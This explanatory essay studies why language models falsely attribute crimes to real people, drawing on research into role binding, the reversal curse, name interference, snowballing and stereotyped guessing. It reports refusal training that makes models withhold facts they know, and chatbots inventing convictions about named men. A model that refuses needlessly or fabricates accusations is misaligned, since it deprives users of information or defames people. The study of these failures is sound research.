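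To separate the effect of similar subject matter from that of shared documents, researchers could adapt the method of Tong and colleagues and train a model on articles about fictional people. No article would mention any of these people together with a particular fictional crime or anyone involved in it. Some of them would appear in articles very similar to those about the culprit, and the rest in articles about unrelated subjects. If the model later accused the first group more often, similarity of subject would be enough to produce a false accusation. None of the experiments described here has made that comparison.

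## How the reporter of a crime becomes its culprit

Counts of shared documents can't tell a reporter from a criminal, but a language model also processes words in order, and the order usually settles who did what. Compare these two sentences:

- The clerk reported the director for taking bribes.
- The director reported the clerk for taking bribes.

"The clerk reported the manager for fraud" and "The manager reported the clerk for fraud" contain the same words, but the clerk is the whistleblower in the first sentence and the culprit in the second. *Binding* means keeping each person tied to the right role. A model that gets the people and the scandal right but binds them wrongly could produce an error like the one that listed Brian Hood among the guilty in a scandal he had exposed.

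To tell who reported whom, a model has to combine word order with small words such as "was" and "by". "The director was reported by the clerk for taking bribes" means the same as "The clerk reported the director for taking bribes", even though it names the director first. Common sense often helps with roles, since a ball can't kick a boy. But it doesn't help much with real people, because a person's name gives little clue to whether they took bribes or exposed them.

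### Do models represent who did what?

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to represent roles. They used four pretrained models without any fine-tuning: BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, Llama 2 with 7 billion, and Persimmon with 8 billion. At each stage of its calculation, or *layer*, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers took the list for the final full stop as the model's representation of the whole sentence. (For BERT they used a special token that serves the same purpose.) They then compared pairs of sentences by *cosine similarity*:

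cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". The researchers compared each one with a passive version that kept the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reversed them ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the original was closer to the reversed version than to the passive one. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs found the passive version more similar. They judged the reversed version no more similar to the original than a sentence with different roles, grammar, nouns and verbs.

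This shows that grammar influences the representation as a whole more than roles do, but a small part of it could still record the roles. Denning and colleagues looked for such a part in the second experiment, using 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a simple classifier to tell from two representations whether the giver and receiver were the same in both sentences, and tested it on grammatical forms it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from one layer of GPT-2, but accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the forms tested, so the classifier had hardly found a general marker of roles.

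The attention heads, which carry information between tokens, gave a much better result. Using the best head, the classifier matched roles with 79% accuracy. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most grammatical forms. This test was possible only in BERT, because it needs attention to run both forwards and backwards along the sentence. For a rough comparison, about 70% of human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles.

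Learning to predict words can teach a model to pick out roles, at least in BERT, but the roles have only a weak effect on how it represents the sentence. This makes role swaps easier to understand, but it doesn't show that a chatbot will make them, because the researchers never asked the models a question or tested whether the attention heads affect the next word. The models are also small and old by today's standards, and a more complex classifier might have found role information that the one they used missed.

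### Information that is present but unused

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models' answers by giving them statements like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and having them complete "Bob is the one who prepares", where the correct answer is "drinks". The open model Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, were mostly right.

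The task is difficult because two people share one object, so the model has to bind both of them at the word "food". Most models were almost perfect when the statements were split into four short sentences. A journalist could easily write "Y committed and X reported the fraud", which has the same structure, but most sentences about crimes are simpler, so this weakness can't account for most role swaps. The best models have also largely overcome it.

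The same study found information inside a model that the model didn't use to answer a direct question. After Qwen3-32B had processed "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the researchers could read Alice's height from the model's representations of the words about Bob. They then took a prompt in which Alice was not tall and replaced the representations of the words about Bob with those from a prompt in which she was. This hardly changed the model's answer to whether the list included anyone tall, but doing the same with the words about Alice did change it. The copy of Alice's trait stored with the words about Bob did help the model judge whether two neighbours in the list had opposite traits.

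*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often the right answer can be read from a model's internal state when its output is wrong. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, 64 random tokens as a distraction, and a question about which word was paired with one of the nouns. Fourteen open models made enough errors to study. On average, a simple classifier recovered the correct word in about 32% of the wrong cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The figure reached 65% in one model and was close to chance in the weakest.

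To test whether this information could change the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the internal state of eight models towards the partner the classifier had read from it, without telling the system which partner was correct. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, and a shift of the same size in a random direction corrected fewer errors. The method also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

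A model that gives a false answer about a whistleblower may therefore still contain the true version. But the classifier failed in about two-thirds of the errors, and in those cases the correct pairing may have been missing. The experiment tested models of at most 14 billion parameters on word pairs in a prompt, so the 32% isn't an estimate for biographies written by a current chatbot.

### Facts learned in only one direction

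When a fact is in the model's parameters instead of the prompt, the order in which the training text presented it also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the same direction and 0% in reverse, where the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

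This failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" is called the *reversal curse*. Berglund and colleagues found signs of it with real people too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time.

Suppose newspapers always wrote "The man who exposed the bribes was X". A model might learn to answer "Who exposed the bribes?" and still be unable to say what X did. Other sentences in the same articles would probably mention bribery after X's name, so the model could link X to the scandal without recalling his role, and might then describe him as one of the culprits.

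However, the reversal curse differs from a role swap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B doesn't always give a valid reversal. If X exposed Y, it follows that Y was exposed by X, but not that Y exposed X. A model with the reversal curse fails to make the valid inference, whereas the false output about Hood amounted to an invalid one. The curse can keep a model from retrieving the fact that would have prevented a false accusation, but something else, such as a strong association, has to produce the accusation.

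The reversal curse arises because models learn to predict later words from earlier ones and get no practice at the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training in only one direction leaves the parameters needed for the other direction at zero.

Different training can partly repair this. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to restore hidden words in a sentence. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. If the training never hid the first-named person or thing, accuracy fell to zero. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model had stored them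 separately. If real facts work the same way, teaching a model that X exposed the bribes might not correct its answer when someone asks who exposed them.

The gap is much smaller in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first checking whether a model could complete each fact in its original passage and then asking about it in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for the models than direct ones, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models learned the reversed facts but have trouble retrieving them. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the result may not hold for someone whose name appears only in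 a few local news reports.

### People who share a name

Binding is harder still when two people have the same or similar names. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, explain how training on one person can alter a model's representation of another. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of internal activity that their names produce. If a training step involves both people, it changes a by

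Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the penalty for wrong predictions and η is the step size. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the penalty for the first person. The second term is a correction meant for the second person, but it also moves a if the two patterns overlap.

For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1. A correction meant for the second person then moves the first person's representation half as far as an equally large correction meant for the first. It would have no effect on the first person's representation if the patterns didn't overlap, and the full effect if they were identical. The formula describes a single layer and leaves out some parts of a real model, but Wang and Sun expect the interference to build up over many layers.

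The test used artificial people, each with a unique combination of a first and a last name. The models had a design that lets them learn reversed facts, which standard models in the same test could not do at all. As more people shared each first or last name, the models got worse at reversing facts. In the deeper models, performance dropped almost to zero when 20 people shared each name. Replacing part of the model with a memory layer that keeps different names apart helped a great deal.

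This is good evidence that shared names interfere with learning. But Wang and Sun measured how well the models reversed facts, not whether one person's crimes turned up in another's biography. Real people with exactly the same name are also a harder case than the artificial people in the study, because their names become identical tokens and only the surrounding text can distinguish them. The memory layer would give both people a single entry.

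Models can also choose the wrong person when two people share a name and the records of both are available. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) examines assistants that send emails, move appointments and delete files. The models never chose the wrong tool, but some emailed the wrong Alex. When a request to delete an old document matched several files, models sometimes picked one instead of recognising the ambiguity. Adding rules that take account of which person or file the user means prevented such actions in the test.

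Sending an email to the wrong person differs from writing a false biography, but both can result from confusing two people, as when Bing's summary wrongly attributed another man's prison sentence to the aviation teacher Jeffery Battle.

### Errors made with the source in view

Summaries provide the most direct evidence that models misread the text they are given. In one part of the test by Ravichander and colleagues, models summarised 1,278 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Software broke each summary into separate statements and checked them against the article. For the models that summarised better, 2% to 9% of the statements lacked support in the article.

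The researchers then examined 100 of these unsupported statements by hand and found that 83% came from misreading the article and 17% from adding outside information. One small model, Olmo, produced 11 of the 17 additions. With a sample of 100, the 83% could easily be off by seven points either way. It is also a share of the errors, so if 3% of the statements in a model's summaries are false and the same share applies, about 25 in every 1,000 statements will be misreadings.

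Common errors included naming the wrong person or thing and using the wrong predicate. A statement that swaps a witness and a defendant could fall into either group, but the 83% isn't a rate of role swaps because it also includes mistakes about times, places and the links between sentences. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested newer tools on a journalist's task. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM questions about 300 documents they had collected on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. These percentages are rough because there were so few answers and one researcher judged all of them.

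The tools rarely invented people or numbers. They more often turned an attributed opinion into a fact, for example by presenting a senator's view of TikTok's dangers as established. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. It is also a failure of binding, because the claim is no longer connected to the person who made it. In a summary of a trial, the same error would turn "the prosecutor said that X took the money" into "X took the money", which presents an allegation as a finding of guilt even though every name and event is correct.

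Giving a model the right documents removes some causes of false answers. It supplies facts that the model never learned or that date from after its training. It also avoids the reversal curse, since Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact in the prompt. But the model still has to work out who did what in those documents, and this gets harder as they get longer.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters look up a pairing in a prompt. A typical prompt listed four people and the food or drink each one loves, ending with Tim and tea, and then asked what Tim loves. They found that the models combine three signals: the position of the pair in the list, the name in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. Normally all three lead to "tea". To separate them, the researchers transferred internal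 states between prompts so that each signal led to a different answer. The following score for entry i in the list predicted the results well:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

The positions p, l and r are the entries the three signals point to, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the position signal also raises the score of neighbouring entries. In a list of 20, this curve was narrow at the beginning and end but wide in the middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the list with thousands of words of filler, the name signal weakened and the position signal became more blurred.

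If the pattern in these lists also holds for news reports, a model that names the wrong person will most likely name someone mentioned near the right one. In a long article about a trial, that could be a lawyer, a witness or a victim.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found that models given long prompts often choose the wrong candidate because it appeared more recently. When Qwen2.5-3B made such errors, a simple classifier could still read the correct value from its internal state 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Repeating the correct pairing close to the question raised the model's score from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400. However, the researchers already knew which pairing to repeat. A search assistant would first have to reliably pick out the sentence with the right roles, which is most of the problem.

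Court reporters are an especially difficult case for retrieval. A search for a reporter's name will find the articles he wrote about other people's crimes. Some newspapers withhold the defendant's name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. Even when the search finds accurate material about the right man, the model must still connect his name with writing the article rather than with the crime to avoid a false accusation.

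## How stereotypes and stock stories supply the details

When a language model lacks facts about an individual, it fills in details typical of similar people and events. ChatGPT's false story about Holmen included a 21-year prison sentence, and its false story about Turley included a trip to Alaska. Neither detail appears to come from a real event, so a mix-up over who did what can't explain them.

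A *schema* is a general pattern of how a kind of event usually goes, used to fill in missing details. In the schema of a bribery scandal, an official takes a bribe, investigators find out, and a trial ends in a prison sentence. A *stereotype* is a belief about what the members of a group are like, such as that engineers are men. Both ideas come from research on people, but they also help sort the errors of language models.

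ChatGPT's false claim that Hood pleaded guilty and went to prison fits the schema, because bribery cases in the news tend to end that way no matter who is involved. The claim would reflect a stereotype if the model made it more readily about men than about women, or about people with surnames from a certain country. An experimenter can test for a schema by changing the kind of event while keeping the person the same, and for a stereotype by changing the person's apparent group while keeping the event the same.

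### How one false detail leads to the next

Author lists are a simple example of a schema. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could name who wrote 9,108 scientific papers, given only their titles and years. For medical papers with one author, the models listed an average of 3.1 names, 2.9 of them false. For mathematics papers with one author, they listed an average of 2.1 names, 1.9 of them false. Medical papers in the sample have about five authors on average, and mathematics papers about two. The models had apparently learned how long author lists usually are in each field and added names accordingly. The prompt asked for a comma-separated list, which may have encouraged extra names, but it was the same for both fields.

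In a story, each detail also affects the next. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers about X, the court reporter, falsely say that he was charged with taking bribes, 5% that he pleaded guilty, and 5% that he went to prison. If these details were independent, all three would appear in 0.05³ of the answers, or 1 in 8,000. But if a guilty plea follows the charge 60% of the time and prison follows the plea 70% of the time, the whole false story appears in 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.1% of the answers, or about 1 in 48.

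One false step is therefore enough for the model to produce a complete story. The plea and the sentence follow from the charge and add no evidence for it, so a detailed accusation is no more likely to be true than a vague one.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) calls this *hallucination snowballing*. In one example, GPT-4 falsely gave 13 as a factor of 9,677 while justifying an answer. When asked in a separate session, it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor. GPT-4 could therefore recognise the error, and probably made it because it fitted the text already written. A user could check each detail of an accusation in a new conversation, but this would only help if the model had some information that contradicted the detail.

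*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that hallucinations snowball faster in larger models and attributes this to their conditioning on their own output. Larger models don't necessarily make more false claims overall, since they may make the first mistake less often. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) reports that when models described series of images, disturbing the first tenth of the frames increased invented behaviour more than disturbing any later part. This is only indirect evidence of snowballing, because the researchers disturbed the model's input and not its own words.

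Errors also became more common further down the author lists. Among answers with at least one correct author, the first author GPT-4o listed was wrong 34.2% of the time and the tenth 75.5%. People who cite a paper usually name its first author and seldom its tenth, which would explain this pattern more simply than snowballing.

A model can reuse a small set of stories. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) had Llama 2 write random biographies of fictional notable people and found that fine-tuned versions varied them more. So the repetition isn't inevitable, but more varied false stories would be no better for the people in them.

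### Guessing facts from a surname

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the training data that does not determine the facts about an individual. For example, people whose surnames end in "-kov" are often born in Russia, but someone named Petkov may have been born elsewhere. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model's errors change as such a link gets stronger.

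They made up 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The design comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which chose nearly all the attributes independently at random. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier work showed that small models store facts from made-up biographies much as large models store real facts.

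Wang and colleagues then tied surnames to attributes. The strength of the link is ρ, the probability that a person is simply given the attribute that goes with their surname. Otherwise, the attribute is drawn at random from all possible values. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 of these people, and tested them on people who were absent from the training text.

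If an attribute has K possible values, the value that goes with the surname has probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, because a random draw will sometimes pick it too. Every other value has probability (1 − ρ)/K. Wang and colleagues don't state K, but most attributes in *Physics of Language Models* had between 100 and 1,000 values, so 200 is a reasonable choice. Suppose a model has learned how surnames go with birthplaces, knows nothing else about 10,000 people, and always gives the most likely birthplace.

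| Strength of the link (ρ) | Model's confidence in its answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 5,025 | 4,975 |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 9,005 | 995 |

A stronger link produces fewer errors but makes each one harder to catch, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in every row. At ρ = 0.9, the model is wrong about 995 people and just as confident about them as about everyone else. It gives each person's true birthplace a probability of 0.0005, about 1,800 times less than the false one. A filter that blocks answers below 80% confidence would block none of these errors, whereas at ρ = 0 it would block every answer.

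Wang and colleagues tested five methods of detecting hallucinations. Three measure confidence from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The other two look at its internal state and include a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise false answers. For the main test, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training text and created impostors by changing their middle names. They then asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups to see whether the methods could flag the answers about impostors. Some methods did this well at ρ = 0, but most were unreliable by ρ = 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, after further training on web text mixed with the made-up biographies.

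An impostor has no birthplace, so every answer about one counts as a hallucination. But if a real person from the same population were missing from the training text, a guess based on their surname would be right about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9. Although the experiment shows that the detectors can't distinguish a remembered fact from a guess, it doesn't show that most such guesses about real people would be false.

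### Training models to refuse

Developers can also try to prevent guessing by training a model to abstain. Wang and colleagues added fine-tuning examples in which the correct answer to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". They tested models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 people who appeared in the training text and 5,000 who did not. The names in both groups came from the same distribution, so the models couldn't rely on unusual names to decide when to refuse.

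As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions correctly about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Larger models did no better. A closer look at a medium-sized model showed that nearly all its mistakes about known people were unnecessary refusals. So the training caused the model to withhold facts about people it had read about, and it still invented facts about unknown people.

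Refusals also didn't carry over from one attribute to another. Training the medium-sized model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthplace, for example, didn't help it refuse a question about the stranger's employer. If chatbots behave the same way, developers who train a model to refuse questions about harmless personal details can't assume that it will refuse questions about criminal records. But even the largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards, so the results are a weak guide to how refusal training works in a commercial chatbot.

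Detection and refusal also got worse when the researchers tied the wording of questions to one attribute other than a name, such as a person's profession. A model may therefore answer a question because it is worded like questions that usually have an answer.

### Why detection fails in theory

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a much simpler model. Each person is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region, 99% of the labels are +1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another region, 99% are −1. In the rest of the sphere, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the model can only memorise them. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output, and a detector flags any answer with confidence below a fixed threshold.

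According to the theorem, a model that fits all its training data and also predicts well on new points will, given enough data, have a confidence of about 0.98 wherever the labels are predictable, including at points it has never seen. A detector with any threshold below 0.98 will therefore miss these guesses. A model that only memorised its training data would be easy to check but useless for predicting anything new.

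The proof has a small gap, because the model's confidence is exactly 1 on the points it has memorised, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them from the guesses. Real models are unlikely to show such a clear separation. In the experiments with artificial people, detection got worse even when measured across all possible thresholds.

### Tests on real models

Nobody can measure ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues instead measured the Jaccard overlap on Wikipedia between the people and things named in a question and those named in the model's answer. They took the questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each one ten times. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B.

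As the overlap increased, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. This isn't a problem in itself, because such answers are also more often right. But in the two smaller models, every detection method got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing where overlap was highest. The researchers couldn't try these methods on GPT-5 because outsiders can't access its internal state. The overlap measure also doesn't separate links between groups and attributes from links between individuals and facts, so this part of the study doesn't show how many errors come from stereotypes.

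One of the errors concerned a real person, the computer scientist Sarita Adve. When asked which academic society had elected her in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the association and only 0.0099 with the academy, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on her profession. That is plausible, but Adve's own name also overlaps more with the association (0.0006) than with the academy (0.0002), so the model could have made the same mistake without relying on what is usual for computer scientists.

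### Is a calibrated guess still wrong?

Doctors and insurers routinely use facts about groups, and a model that couldn't would be much less useful. If the model from the table had output "She was probably born in Russia, judging by her surname", the sentence would have been a reasonable estimate with the reason included. It would need no correction, even if she was in fact born in Canada.

"She was born in Russia" is different, because it presents a fact about a group as a fact about her. Even the 9,005 correct answers are defective as knowledge, because the model would have produced the same sentence about any stranger with that surname, wherever the person was born. Calibration cannot reveal this defect.

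Whether the guess also wrongs the person depends largely on its subject. A false birthplace is usually a nuisance. But all the errors fall on people who are unusual for their group, and the same people bear them every time somebody asks. Some would add that judging people by their group is unfair even when the guess is true. That objection seems about right for guesses about a criminal record, though too strong for guesses about a birthplace.

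Calibration doesn't excuse a false accusation, which is a failure of knowledge and also wrongs the person accused. If 1% of court reporters had a fraud conviction, a calibrated model with no other information about a reporter, X, would put the probability that he had one at 1%, and would say no if it had to answer yes or no. A model that falsely calls him a fraudster therefore isn't applying a true statistic about reporters. It may have learned a false one, or started from a leading question or an earlier mistake.

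### Bias in invented people

Models' guesses about groups are often not calibrated. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of fictional people. Some prompts stated the person's sex, ethnicity or generation, and others gave only a name that suggested it. GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of the people with male names and all of those with female names politically liberal. When prompts specified sex, Command R+ made 70% of the men conservative but only 18% of the women. Llama 3.1 70B made every baby boomer a conservative.

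A model can produce outputs like these even when its probabilities are right. If it assigns a 60% probability to a baby boomer being conservative and always picks the most likely answer, it will portray every baby boomer as conservative. But accurate probabilities can't explain why GPT-4o mini portrayed nearly every man as liberal, because the study's figures imply that only about a quarter of American men are.

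Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, had five models invent people to match answers to personality questionnaires. The models tended to produce young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners. When the researchers raised the scores for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. A similar stereotype, leading from an unpleasant trait to a group, could matter in a case like Turley's, where the prompt describes a kind of misconduct and the model supplies the person.

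Studies of fictional people show which traits a model treats as typical of a group, but they involve no false claims about anyone. A model inventing a person has no facts to get wrong, so it may rely on stereotypes more than when describing a real one. The results therefore don't provide an estimate of how often a model will say something false about real people in the same group.

### When only the name or gender changes

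Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, anonymised Wikipedia biographies and made male and female versions of them. Two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Alpaca, then wrote a reference letter for each version. The letters for men contained significantly more *agentic* sentences, which present someone as a leader or a person who gets things done. In letters based on the same comedian's biography, ChatGPT praised the man's "natural comedic talent" and called the woman "a joy to work with". Software found no support for either passage in the biography.

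The letters showed gender bias, but Wan and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that the invented sentences amplified it. The researchers tested whether the invented sentences in men's letters were more formal, positive and agentic than the full letters, and whether those in women's letters were less so. In each of the six comparisons, the result was highly significant for one gender, while the p-value for the other was 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference went the opposite way. ChatGPT's invented sentences, for example, were less agentic than the full letters for both women and men.

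In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) put 470 first names into real biographies of people in 28 occupations and asked four open models to identify each person's occupation. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. The correlation between accuracy and the share of women among people with a given name was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians.

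One of the biographies described a pastor who wrote Christian books for sports fans. Llama correctly identified the occupation when the name was Luis or Logan, but wrongly answered "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. The biography never said that the person was a pastor, so the name probably had more influence than it would have in a clearer one. Still, this shows that a stereotype can affect a model's answer even when the model is given a true account of the person.

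The researchers could also use a model's internal state to measure how strongly it associated a name with women. This measure partly predicted which occupations would show bias, but it missed some and wrongly pointed to others. Mentioning a job made the models associate names more strongly with men or women, especially names that both men and women use.

### Real women and men

*Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name real people, namely the winners of Oscars and Nobel Prizes and the founders of start-ups. The figures below are from the least random setting and include both false names and refusals to answer.

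| Answers that failed to name the right person | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel Prize winners | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Start-up founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on women than on men among Oscar winners, but better on women among Nobel Prize winners. Fame probably explains much of this, since the women with Nobel Prizes had far more search results than the men, while actresses had somewhat fewer than actors. The gap for Oscar winners was no longer statistically significant in GPT-4.

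GPT-4 failed less often on female founders, but it was more likely to invent a name and so attribute their companies to someone else. It refused to answer more often when the founder was a man. A count of failures alone would not show this difference.

The false names also followed stereotypes about industries. Women had founded more than half of the law and policy companies on the list, but only 20% of the names the models returned for them were female. When GPT-3.5 listed several founders, the additional names were increasingly male. For Nobel Prizes, however, about 15% of GPT-4's false names were female, compared with roughly 5% of the real winners. In physics, the female share was higher because the model kept wrongly naming Marie Curie, which looks more like an effect of her fame than of a stereotype about physicists.

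### Little ethnic skew in invented authors

The authorship study by Zhong and colleagues found only a modest ethnic skew. They used software to sort surnames into 12 ethnic categories and compared the models' false author names with the real author names on 1.9 million papers. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the real names and 17.3% of the false ones. Across all 12 categories, the difference was practically negligible. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two distributions match and rises as they diverge, was between 0.031 and 0.035 in the three models.

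Counting each distinct false name only once showed a small skew, with V between 0.09 and 0.10. English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common as in the real data, Korean names 1.4 to 1.8 times, and Russian names 0.60 to 0.67 times. The models therefore used a wider variety of names from some groups than from others, but a user would see roughly the same mix of ethnicities as in the scientific literature.

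This is good evidence against a large overall skew. However, a model could match the overall distribution and still rely on stereotypes, for example by giving Chinese names to papers on one subject and German names to papers on another. A model that guessed authors from accurate group statistics would produce very little skew. The comparison also depends on software that guesses ethnicity from surnames, which Zhong and colleagues call a noisy measure. The prompt gave the models no option to abstain, so the results don't show whether they would do so more often for some groups than for others.

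These findings don't contradict the evidence of gender bias. Rhue and colleagues compared false names with the real founders in each industry, and a stereotype can show up within an industry even if the overall totals look right. Comparing ethnicity in the same way within narrow research subjects would be a stronger test than the overall totals.

### The missing evidence on invented crimes

A false author, a missed founder and a stereotyped reference letter can all do harm, but none of these studies measured how often models falsely attribute crimes to real people from different groups. The nearest result concerns GPT-3, a model from 2020. Abid and colleagues, cited by Wang, Brignac and colleagues, found that prompts containing the word "Muslim" led it to produce violent language. This gives good reason to suspect that false accusations could also follow religious or ethnic lines, but the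 prompts named a group rather than real individuals.

To test whether a language model falsely accuses some groups of people more often than others, researchers would need to ask it about real people with no criminal record and count the false accusations. They would have to match the people across groups by occupation and by how much has been written about them, and exclude anyone who shares a name with a criminal. Otherwise a difference between groups could reflect fame, subject matter or mistaken identity rather than stereotypes.

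Bernklau, Hood, Walters, Holmen, Battle and Turley are all men. Most people convicted of crimes are men, so a model that followed the usual pattern of crime reports might well accuse men more often. But six cases that reached the press are far too few to establish this.

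## Why the model answers when it only recognises the name

Developers fine-tune chatbots to abstain when they lack a fact about someone, rather than fill the gap with a stereotype or a stock story. Abstention often fails because recognising a name is different from knowing the fact asked for. Many people recognise the name of the mathematician Emmy Noether but couldn't say where she was born. Language models have an internal signal that a name is one they have facts about, which researchers call *entity recognition*. The signal depends on the name, so it can be strong even when the model doesn't have the particular fact the user wants.

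A model can recognise the name of X, the invented court reporter, without having learned much about his life, because his name appears in hundreds of articles about other people.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, where most of them worked. Individual units inside a model are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or the symptoms of a disease. For each prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.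 The graph describes the substitute, so they also changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The researchers gave Haiku a document that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name, and it continued with "Pickleball". Almost any sport would have been a reasonable continuation. When they asked Haiku, as a chatbot, which sport Batkin played, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning had evidently added something that blocked the guess.

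According to the graph, the words about sport activated features that lead to naming a sport. At the same time, the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to an apology and seem to be active by default. The name strengthened these through a group of unknown-name features, which seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. The "can't answer" features had a stronger effect than the sport features.

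Michael Jordan's name activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. With little left to block an answer, the model responded "Basketball". On this account, Haiku refuses unless a familiar name or topic switches the refusal off.

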